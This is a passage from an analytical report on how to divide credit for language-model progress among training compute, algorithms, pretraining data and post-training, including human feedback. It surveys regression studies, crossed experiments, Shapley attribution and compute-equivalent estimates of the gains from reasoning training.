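Using log shares also means assuming that the software gain is the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by comparing transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM design. A transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. A developer who bought more chips each year but kept the transformer unchanged would therefore still see the software gain over the LSTM grow.

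The measured rate of progress then depends on the baseline. The same paper considers a series of increasingly large models that all use one modern design. Their software gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer.

### Regression across released models

A regression estimates how a score changes with each of several inputs while the others stay fixed. It needs no new training runs, only data on models that already exist. Mertens and colleagues used 809 language models and the equation

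ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε.

Here y is the score on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, and C is training compute. The term δ depends on when the model came out, ν depends on which developer made it, and ε is whatever remains. Dividing an effect by β converts it into compute, so the gain from software shared across the field is 10^(δ/β). For the latest models compared with the earliest, δ is 0.69 and β is 0.79, which gives a factor of 7.5.

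Dividing by β makes the result fragile. Mertens and colleagues also fitted the equation to smaller groups of models, and the same conversion gives about 2 for the 122 models from major developers but about 50 for the larger half of those. In that half, δ is 0.80, only slightly higher than in the full sample, so most of the difference from 7.5 comes from β, which falls to 0.47. A lower β means that compute seems to help less, so it would take more compute to match a given improvement.

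β is hard to estimate because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software. Epoch AI names this as a limitation of its regression on language models from 2012 to 2023. If the two always rose together, the data couldn't show which one had lowered the loss.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by estimating the effect of compute only within families of models that share the same algorithms and data. They write capability as k · ln C + b, where C is compute and b is software quality. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their average values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give a factor of about 6 a year. But they had only three suitable families, all from Meta's Llama series, and the factor ranged from 1 to 50 depending on the family.

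Regressions are even less informative about human feedback, because developers don't publish how much they used. The equation above spreads the effect of feedback over δ, ν and ε. It would count a practice that every developer adopted at once as shared progress, and include the effect of one company's unusually good annotators in that company's term.

Some regressions also measure how much an input explains the differences between models, rather than how much it improved them, which is what people usually want to know. Mertens and colleagues calculate how much of the variation among the 809 models each term explains. If feedback had helped every model equally, it would explain none of that variation, however large the gain.

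### Changing one thing, or crossing old and new

A more direct method is to train two models that differ in one stage and subtract one score from the other. The comparisons of InstructGPT with its demonstration-trained version and of Olmo 3 before and after DPO used this method. Such comparisons require no assumptions about the rest of the industry, but each measures a stage's value only in one recipe, at one model size and at one place in the training order.

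Gains measured one at a time can't simply be multiplied together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured several improvements to network design and training separately, and the product of their gains was 21.7. A model with all of the improvements had a gain of only 7.9, presumably because some of them solve the same problems. To catch clashes between changes early, Reflection AI periodically combines many proposed changes and trains the next larger model in its series with them.

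An experiment can compare the effects of two inputs by pairing the old version of each with the new version of the other. Epoch AI describes an early example by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, who studied programs that solve logic puzzles known as SAT problems. They ran solvers from 2019 on computers from about 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so better software had helped about as much as better hardware.

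Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, did something similar for language models. They chose seven public training recipes and seven public collections of text to represent the state of the art at different times from 2019 to 2025, and trained a small model on every combination. The sum of one effect for the recipe and one for the text explained 88% of the variation in test scores. They concluded that improvements in recipes and in text are mostly independent.

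Their compute figures fit that conclusion less well. A year of progress in recipes alone was equivalent to using 1.24 times as much compute, and a year of progress in text alone to using 1.51 times as much. If the gains multiplied, a year of both together would be equivalent to 1.87 times as much, but the measured figure was 1.57. Over six years, the multiplied rate compounds to a factor of about 43, and the measured rate to about 15.

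Crossing is the most informative of these methods, but the number of models it requires grows quickly. A full test of four inputs, each either old or new, requires 16 models. Patel and Han could train 49 because each took about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly two million times less than the pretraining of Nemotron 3 Ultra. Inputs that matter little at that size may matter a lot in a commercial model, and vice versa.

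### When inputs need each other

Suppose a developer tests a model with and without extra compute, and with and without human feedback, and gets these scores.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without extra compute | 20 | 30 |
| With extra compute | 40 | 70 |

The total gain is 50 points. If the developer adds compute first, compute accounts for 20 points and feedback for the other 30. If the developer adds feedback first, feedback accounts for 10 points and compute for 40. Feedback's share of the gain is therefore 60% or 20% depending on the order, even though the four models are the same.

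Shapley averaging, a method from game theory, averages the gain from adding each input over every possible order of adding them. Compute gets (20 + 40)/2 = 30 points and feedback gets (30 + 10)/2 = 20. The shares always add up to the total gain, and no input benefits from its place in the order. With n inputs there are n! orders, so four inputs have 24.

Most researchers can't train all the models this would require, so they usually fit a formula to existing models and use it to predict the missing scores, as Erdil and Besiroglu did in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). Their formula was nonlinear, so they couldn't read the shares off its coefficients and had to use Shapley averaging. Any mistakes in the formula carry over to the shares.

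Shapley averaging gives each input a definite share of the gain, but that share depends on a choice about how to divide joint effects. In the example, compute alone adds 20 points, feedback alone adds 10, and another 20 appear only when both are present. Shapley averaging splits those 20 equally, which credits compute with 30 points and feedback with 20. Dividing them in proportion to what each input achieves alone would give compute about 33 points and feedback about 17. No further experiment could show which division is right, because taking away either input removes all 20 joint points.

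The result even depends on how the inputs are listed. Suppose the extra compute required new chips and a new data centre, and neither was useful without the other. If they count as two inputs instead of one, Shapley averaging gives 16.7 points each to the chips, the data centre and feedback. Feedback's credit falls by 3.3 points, although the models have not changed. Listing demonstrations and preference votes separately could likewise change the total for feedback.

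The example also shows why Patel and Han's 88% is weaker evidence of independence than it seems. The sum of separate effects for compute and feedback explains 93% of the variation in the four scores above, even though 40% of the total gain depends on having both. Some of the unexplained 12% in Patel and Han's grid is noise, since they trained only one model for each combination.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning do seem to need each other, as Bansal and colleagues' experiments suggested. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained small models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on generated examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the share of puzzles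 solved roughly followed

R = f(L) + g · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref),

where L is the loss after pretraining, C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. A tenfold rise in C_RL adds g to the score. But g was larger for models that had seen more games in pretraining, so some of the gain depended on both stages.

The team found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, using copies saved after 10 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining. In both cases the formula holds only while scores are still rising steadily. As often happens in mathematics, reinforcement learning on chess clearly raised pass@1 but, for the larger models, barely changed pass@16.

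Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, makes a similar point about the rise of reinforcement learning for language models. The algorithms improved, but pretrained models had also become good enough to succeed at some tasks by themselves, so the training had successes to reward. Crediting the resulting gains to either the algorithms or the pretrained models alone would be arbitrary.

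Questions about a particular decision are easier to answer. A developer deciding whether to pay for feedback can expect a gain of 30 points if it already has the extra compute, and 10 points if it doesn't. Both figures are correct, but neither is feedback's share of progress in general.

### Common biases

Even when inputs don't depend on each other, flaws in the data can shift credit between them.

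- Undisclosed compute affects most studies of commercial models. Mertens and colleagues had to use an outsider's estimates for some of the largest. If an estimate is three times too low, the model's software will look three times better than it is. Their main findings held when they left these models out.
- Benchmark-targeted training can raise a score without a matching rise in general ability, and the conversion into compute then exaggerates the gain. Epoch AI suspects that this effect is fairly small, because models do carry over some of what they learn to other tasks. Differences in prompts and tools between tests can also look like differences between models.
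- Distillation, in which a model learns from a larger model's outputs, hides the larger model's compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. That looks like a gain of more than 30 times, but only because the teacher's training doesn't count. Any human feedback that went into the teacher disappears from the account as well. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out for the first of these reasons.
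- Longer thinking at answer time raises scores without adding to training compute. In one case that Davidson and colleagues examined, generating 100 solutions and having a second model choose the best was worth more than 26 times the training compute on a mathematics test, but it made each answer about 200 times as expensive. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they had no data on this cost. When they added ten of them, training compute explained less of the progress among the best models, though still more than any other factor.
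- Many regressions assume that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Mertens and colleagues allowed for differences and found that some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how the last assumption can bias an estimate. If the developers with the best software also use the most data, a regression will attribute some of the software's effect to the data, and software progress will look too slow. But developers with excellent software may need less data to stay ahead. If that is the usual pattern, data will look less useful than it is, and software progress will look too fast.

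Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of software progress of 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% when software quality and the amount of data had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These numbers depend on the size of the assumed differences between developers, and nobody knows which case is more common.

Controlled experiments found a much stronger effect of data on loss than Epoch AI's regression did, with an exponent of about 0.37 instead of 0.04. Taken at face value, this would mean the regression overstated software progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and Epoch AI attributes the difference to the size of the models in its dataset.

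The same problem would affect a regression that included spending on human feedback. If the companies that buy the most feedback also have the best engineers and the cleanest data, feedback would also get credit for gains that came from the engineers and data.

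## How much do computing power, algorithms and pretraining data explain?

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four- to sixfold. At that rate, compute grows more than 15,000-fold in six years. Some of the growth came from better chips and some from developers paying for more chips, but a total in FLOP doesn't separate the two.

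### Better chips, more chips and longer runs

To separate them, Epoch AI measured three trends in frontier models since 2018. The shares below use logarithms, as does the method for dividing up effective compute, and the ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| What grew | Growth per year | Range | Share of the growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
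| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
| Length of the training run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Training compute | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× | |

The first three rates multiply to only 3.6 because developers don't disclose all three figures for every model. For models with complete data, the product of the three figures grew 4.27-fold a year. The split also depends somewhat on which models count as the frontier. If the frontier is the top five models instead of the top ten, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth.

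Epoch AI left out a possible fourth trend, the fraction of a chip's speed that engineers manage to use, because the data are poor and the effect is small. Only 22 models have an estimate, and among those the fraction rose by about 10% a year.

Faster chips explain only about a quarter of the growth in training compute, and a faster chip can also cost more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, cites an Epoch AI figure that the amount of computation a dollar buys grows by about 30% a year. If training compute grows 4.17-fold a year, the cost of a run must rise about 3.2-fold a year, so cheaper computation accounts for just 18% of the growth and higher spending accounts for the rest.

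Longer runs can't keep contributing a third of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier training runs to reach that length around 2027, give or take two years. After that, developers would have to add chips faster or accept slower growth.

Human feedback can't show up anywhere in these figures, since an annotator's working hours add no FLOP.

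### What the extra compute achieved

Mertens and colleagues credit compute with 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. They get this figure by applying their regression to the best model in the earliest part of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the latest part, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, rose from 30.2% for Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for GPT-4.5. This is a rise of 2.5 in log-odds, the scale on which the regression adds up its terms.

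| Source of the change | Contribution in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Software progress shared across the field | +0.7 |
| Differences between the two developers | +0.3 |
| Everything particular to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total (the terms are rounded) | +2.5 |

Compute alone would have raised the score by more than the total improvement. The last term is negative because GPT-4.5 used its compute less effectively, by OpenAI's standards, than Llama 2 70B did by Meta's. The 80% to 90% figure comes from a different calculation, which divides up each model's score separately. Compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

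Dividing up the growth in effective compute gives a similar answer. Between the two models, training compute rose about 5,000-fold, and shared software progress increased effective compute by a further factor of 7.5. On a log scale, training compute accounts for 81% of the growth and shared software for 19%.

But this result depends heavily on which models are compared. Compute rises 5,000-fold over the two and a half years of data, while fivefold annual growth would multiply it by only 56. The jump is so large partly because the comparison starts from Llama 2 70B instead of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. With 56-fold growth and the same software progress, compute's share falls to 67%.

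The figure for GPT-4.5's compute, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is also an outsider's guess. It is eight times Epoch AI's figure for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knows of. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute's contribution would drop from 2.9 to about 2.2, but it would still be the largest term.

Compute matters much less for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the study period, from Google's Flan UL2 to NVIDIA's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and the developers' own techniques contributed about equally. When Mertens and colleagues included smaller developers, the fall was nearly 8,000-fold. Better methods, data and teacher models can therefore provide much of what a company needs to build a cheap model of a given quality, but building the best possible model mostly requires more chips.

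The study provides little evidence about the effect of human feedback, because the regression spreads that effect over several terms. It covers non-reasoning models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and its compute figures are almost entirely for pretraining. Mertens and colleagues added fine-tuning tokens where developers disclosed them, but the results barely changed.

The terms for individual models account for 47% of the variation among all 809 models. Within a single company, a model near the top of the range can be 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom. Fine-tuning could therefore matter a great deal, although failed experiments and specialisation could produce the same spread.

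The results also depend on the test. MMLU-Pro consists of academic multiple-choice questions, and preference training hardly affects scores on them. On difficult competition mathematics, the gain from shared progress was 11-fold, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro, and the spread between models was more than four times as wide. A test of how well answers suit users might give a different split, but Mertens and colleagues did not try one.

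### How fast software improves

Other researchers have focused on the yearly rate of software progress. Epoch AI compared the main estimates, including one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) that also fits a statistical model to data on released AI models.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central figure per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
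| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI (2025) | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025, including post-training | 16–60× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI's guess (2026) | All training | 10× | 2–50× |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable. The first two are 95% intervals. The third shows how much the answer changes with the model family used to measure the effect of compute. The last two are 80% confidence ranges based on personal judgment, and MIRI's range accompanies an overall guess of 20× for the coming year.

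The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's analysis takes a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and draws a line through those models. This measures how quickly the compute needed to catch up falls. A developer that is catching up can learn from published methods and from the outputs of stronger models, while one at the frontier has to work out new methods itself. The median line shows the compute needed falling 16-fold a year, and an average that weights some capability levels more heavily gives 60-fold.

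Lines like these are often based on a handful of models, which can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold improvement were repeated every month, compute efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

The estimate also depends on the statistical method. Ho and colleagues get 6× when they follow the most capable models and 9× when they follow the models with the best software for their compute. According to Epoch AI, an ordinary regression on the same kind of data gives 20×.

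Comparing just two models gives a less precise estimate of software progress but is easier to check. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU. Epoch AI estimates software progress at 2× to 5× a year, using the scores of other non-reasoning GPT models to work out how much more compute GPT-3 would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b.

In February 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho combined this evidence and guessed 10× a year, with a range of 2× to 50×. He considers the evidence shoddy and says his guess might change from day to day. But he doubts it is a coincidence that several methods with different weaknesses all point to fast progress.

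Estimates of how fast software improves vary too widely to determine how much compute and software each contribute. With training compute growing fivefold a year, software accounts for 30% of the growth in effective compute if it improves 2× a year, 59% at 10× and 71% at 50×.

None of these estimates separates the effect of human feedback from that of other software improvements. All except the 2024 study use the scores of finished models, so they include some of the benefits of post-training. If feedback is one of several improvements that together make up a factor of 10 a year, its contribution on the benchmarks used is unlikely to exceed 10× a year and could be nothing.

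### Two changes that pay off at scale

A 10× yearly improvement in software efficiency seems too fast to come from new algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its software would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models have broadly similar designs.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examines the sources of the gains implied by the 2024 estimate of 3× a year, which amount to about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The researchers tested the main changes in network design and training on small models and could account for less than 10-fold. Adding published estimates for better datasets, tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and networks that use only some of their parameters at a time brought the total to about 76-fold.

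Most improvements save the same fraction of compute at every size, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with size. The researchers measured this growth on small models and extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about the compute used to train a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
| A better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7× |
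| All other changes counted | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

The second change corrected a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers with more compute to use most of the increase for larger models and relatively little for more text. A 2022 study of the Chinchilla model found that the number of parameters and the amount of text should grow in proportion. The two rules lead to similar choices for small models but different ones for large models, so the benefit of the correction grows with compute.

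On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total gain, and the two changes together account for 88%. But with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the changes combined give a gain of about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. The extrapolation therefore assumes that the trend holds over a more than 100,000-fold increase in compute, which nobody has tested by training an LSTM that large. Based on an earlier version of the paper, Epoch AI reported a total gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain when the researchers vary the difference in slope by 25% either way, but the size of the total is much less certain. The analysis also leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which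 might come from better data, better tokenizers or many small improvements.

If the explanation is right, much of the measured progress in algorithms came from running an old idea on more chips.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, other than the transformer itself, have produced less than a 10-fold gain in total, or about 30% a year. Its author has never trained a language model and offers the figure as an impression.

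Both works leave out human feedback. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* counts instruction tuning and Constitutional AI among methods that make a model more useful but don't make pretraining more efficient. The essay lists RLHF and DPO as important changes that don't translate into efficiency. That is reasonable when the question is how much computing power a model needs to learn to predict text. It also means the 88% is a share of pretraining efficiency only, so the remaining 12% isn't an upper limit on the value of feedback.

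### Is it mostly data?

If new algorithms produced few of the gains, better training text is the obvious alternative explanation. Epoch AI finds it plausible that data account for most software progress, citing an argument from a researcher who has trained language models.

Early language models learned from lightly filtered web pages. Current ones learn from heavily filtered text and from synthetic text aimed at the tasks developers care about, such as mathematics and programming. The researcher compares this to a child who has prepared for one exam since birth and will do better than an equally talented child who has never seen anything like it. Small models trained on carefully made text, such as Microsoft's Phi series, perform far better than expected for their compute. Developers also pay large sums for expert-written data, which they presumably wouldn't do if it made no difference.

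According to Epoch AI, capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. This fits an explanation based on better data more closely than one based on algorithms that help more at larger scale, because of the two, only better data can explain progress at a constant scale.

The most direct test is the experiment from the last section, which paired each of seven training recipes with each of seven collections of text. At the largest budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 text to 2025 text had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, data therefore account for about two thirds of the combined gain.

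The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 9 billion tokens. The 2025 collection draws on a much larger part of the web and uses a trained classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model. The training recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, with the later ones using better optimisers, better ways of representing word order and several changes that keep training stable.

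These numbers probably do not apply to a commercial model. A small model has little capacity, so each bad page takes up room that a good one could have used. A large model can learn from far more text, and strict filtering may leave too little. The developer would then have to repeat the same text dozens of times, which can be worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

The experiment also understates the value of research on model design, as the researchers who ran it point out. Much of that research aims to prevent large runs from failing, or to let them use more chips and longer inputs. NVIDIA's trouble with unstable training on Nemotron 3 Ultra shows how much stability can matter. Small runs that would have succeeded anyway don't benefit from such work, so a compute multiplier measured on small runs leaves out its benefit.

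The result also depends on the test. The experiment scored models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, computer code, patents and court opinions, did much worse on them than models trained on the older Reddit-based text. The Pile models might have done better on a test of programming or law.

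Other dataset comparisons show smaller effects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a large study with 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another, although the makers of one newer collection claim a 10-fold gain. Ho and colleagues still found progress of 6× a year after removing distilled models, the clearest cases of a model benefiting from another model's data. Epoch AI concludes that data and scale are both important, but that neither fully explains the numbers.

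*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tries to explain one well-documented fall in training costs. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. In 2026, nanochat, a small open project, matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, roughly 600 times less. The suggested factors are 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for code better suited to the hardware, and 8 for better text. Leaving out the hardware, data account for 45% of the gain. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they show that data can be the largest factor without accounting for most of the gain.

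The debate matters for human feedback in the broad sense because "data" can include the text, tasks and grading rules that experts write for training. The argument for data covers all of this, along with filtered web pages and synthetic text. The crossed experiment included none of the expert-written material, since its collections are mostly selections from public web pages. Reddit users' upvotes don't count as human feedback here, because nobody cast them to train a model. The 12-fold gain is evidence about choosing text, so it can't show that paying people to write text works.

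### The faster fall in pretraining loss

All of these studies rely on public information about models, and most of their data end by 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* provided more direct evidence by reporting how well the company's base models since GPT-3.5 predict passages of OpenAI's own code that they weren't trained on.

Log-perplexity, the loss that pretraining lowers, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the third model.

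Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to figures OpenAI produced for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They excluded an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Steady growth in compute wouldn't produce this acceleration. On the usual curve, L = aCᵇ + c, each tenfold rise in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above c, so the yearly falls should get smaller.

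OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a small part to AI systems automating the work. It doesn't say how much came from each. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, attributes the timing to OpenAI's failure to scale up pretraining for two years. Once OpenAI solved the problem, it could apply the research accumulated in that time and a large stock of unused computing power all at once. On this view, 2026 was a year of catching up, and the rate won't last. This seems at least as likely as a lasting change of pace, since the faster trend covers less than a year.

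The record may also be misleading in places. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that cuts text into fewer, longer pieces makes each piece harder to predict, so the change could have hidden real progress. The amount of test text is also small. Comparisons between companies are harder still, although Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. It reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, close to the figure for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

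Even a perfectly measured fall in loss is hard to convert into an equivalent increase in compute, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Suppose the loss falls from 0.80 to 0.76 and the slope b is −0.1. If the lowest possible loss is 0.40, the gap above that minimum has shrunk by a tenth, which is equivalent to using 2.9 times the compute. If the minimum is 0.60, the gap has shrunk by a fifth, which is equivalent to using 9.3 times the compute.

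This measure helps separate the effects of human feedback from those of pretraining, because developers calculate the loss before post-training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Votes, rubrics and graded tasks can affect it only indirectly, for instance when a developer adds a trained model's successful attempts to the next model's pretraining data. If capabilities rise but the loss doesn't fall, the improvement must come from something the loss doesn't measure.

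OpenAI's models seem to have improved between 2023 and late 2025 with little change in their losses. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, and concludes that nearly all the company's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

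Capabilities improved faster even while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress roughly doubled in speed from April 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist writes that the speed-up came from OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's models showed a similar one only in late 2025.

Pretraining may have improved even though the losses are similar. If GPT-5.2's base model reached GPT-4's loss with much less compute, that would be a large gain in efficiency, but OpenAI has not published the compute figures needed to check. Loss measured on code may also not reflect improvements on other kinds of text. Still, the difference between GPT-4o and o3 would be hard to explain by pretraining alone. It includes the effects of everything OpenAI did after pretraining, and reasoning training with automatic checks probably accounts for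 far more of it than people's votes do.

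## How much does post-training as a whole add, measured in compute?

Most of o3's lead over GPT-4o must come from post-training and from the longer reasoning that post-training makes useful. Since 2023, researchers have been estimating how much extra training compute would produce gains of this kind. Their estimates range from no gain to a factor of several thousand, depending mostly on the test used.

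### Single improvements, as of 2023

Davidson and colleagues reviewed more than a dozen published ways to improve a model after pretraining. On the tests where they helped, most improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would have, and some as much as using more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The review also covers better prompts and programs that organise a model's work, which fall outside post-training because they involve no training.

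| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating people who answer questions with a web browser | More than 13× on a question-answering test | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9× on many tests | None | About 10× |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5× on science, more than 67× on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
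| Imitating a larger model's explanations | About 10× on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Judging solutions step by step instead of by the final answer | About 8× on mathematics | 0.001% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT's demonstrations and RLHF | More than 3,900× on following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

The figure for InstructGPT is the product of two gains. Imitating demonstrations raised labelers' opinion of the answers by more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and RLHF then raised it by more than a further 130-fold increase in size did. Davidson and colleagues call the result overly optimistic because the training aimed at exactly what the labelers were judging. A factor can also be huge because extra compute barely helps on that test.

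The step-by-step judgments are human feedback in the narrow sense. A model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a second model picked one to submit. Accuracy was 8 points higher when the second model learned from people's marks on each step instead of from whether the final answer was right. Pretraining with about 200 times the compute added 20 points, so the marks raised accuracy as much as about 8 times the pretraining compute would (200^(8/20)). Using the marks took very little compute, but people had to label 800,000 steps, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

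Adding up such gains would exaggerate the total. The developers of AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, made six successive changes to a 1-billion-parameter model. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the changes lowered the score slightly. Together, the six changes improved the score as much as a little more than 6 times the compute would have, which is about the same gain as from many single techniques in the review.

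### A tenfold gain from reasoning

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the gain from a much larger change, the training that turned GPT-4o into the reasoning model o1. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of reasoning and then used reinforcement learning, so that it could work through a problem at length before answering.

Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They then used the curve to find the compute that matched o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. For example, if ten times the compute triples the odds of a right answer, and reasoning raises a score from 50% to 75%, the odds go from 1 to 3 and the gain is a factor of 10.

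The gain was about 9-fold on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation with two mathematics tests and several versions of o1 and o3, and compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central estimate of about 10-fold. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were based on.

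Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with extended thinking switched off, so Ho and Berg could separate the gain from training from the gain from longer thinking. Moving from 3.5 to 3.7 without extended thinking accounted for roughly half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If the total gain were tenfold, about 3.2-fold would come from training and another 3.2-fold from longer thinking.

All this assumes that the paired models differ mainly in their reasoning training, and Ho and Berg had to guess that they do. Figures Anthropic published in December 2026 support the guess. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists the pretraining losses and the scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

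| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The Claude models show the same pattern. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but index scores of 133 and 140. The similar losses make it unlikely that better pretraining explains the higher score, though they don't prove that the two models share a base. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries, states that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o's base model.

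GPT-4.5 offers a rough check on the size of the gain, because OpenAI made it mainly by scaling up pretraining. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts its pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's. If GPT-4.5 also used ten times as much compute as GPT-4o, then a tenfold increase added 10 points on the index. At that rate, o1's lead of 15.5 points equals the gain from about 35 times the compute, and o3's lead of 22 points the gain from about 160 times. But OpenAI has not published these compute figures, and if GPT-4.5 used 30 times as much as GPT-4o, the factor for o1 rises to nearly 200.

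The gain also depends on the subject. Ho and Berg looked at all the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had scores for paired models. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of them, but raised scores by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. It hardly helped models write fiction or guess where a photograph was taken. Most benchmarks have definite answers that a program can check, and reasoning training suits such tasks best, so an average over benchmarks probably overstates the gain in ordinary use.

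### Paying for the gain at every use

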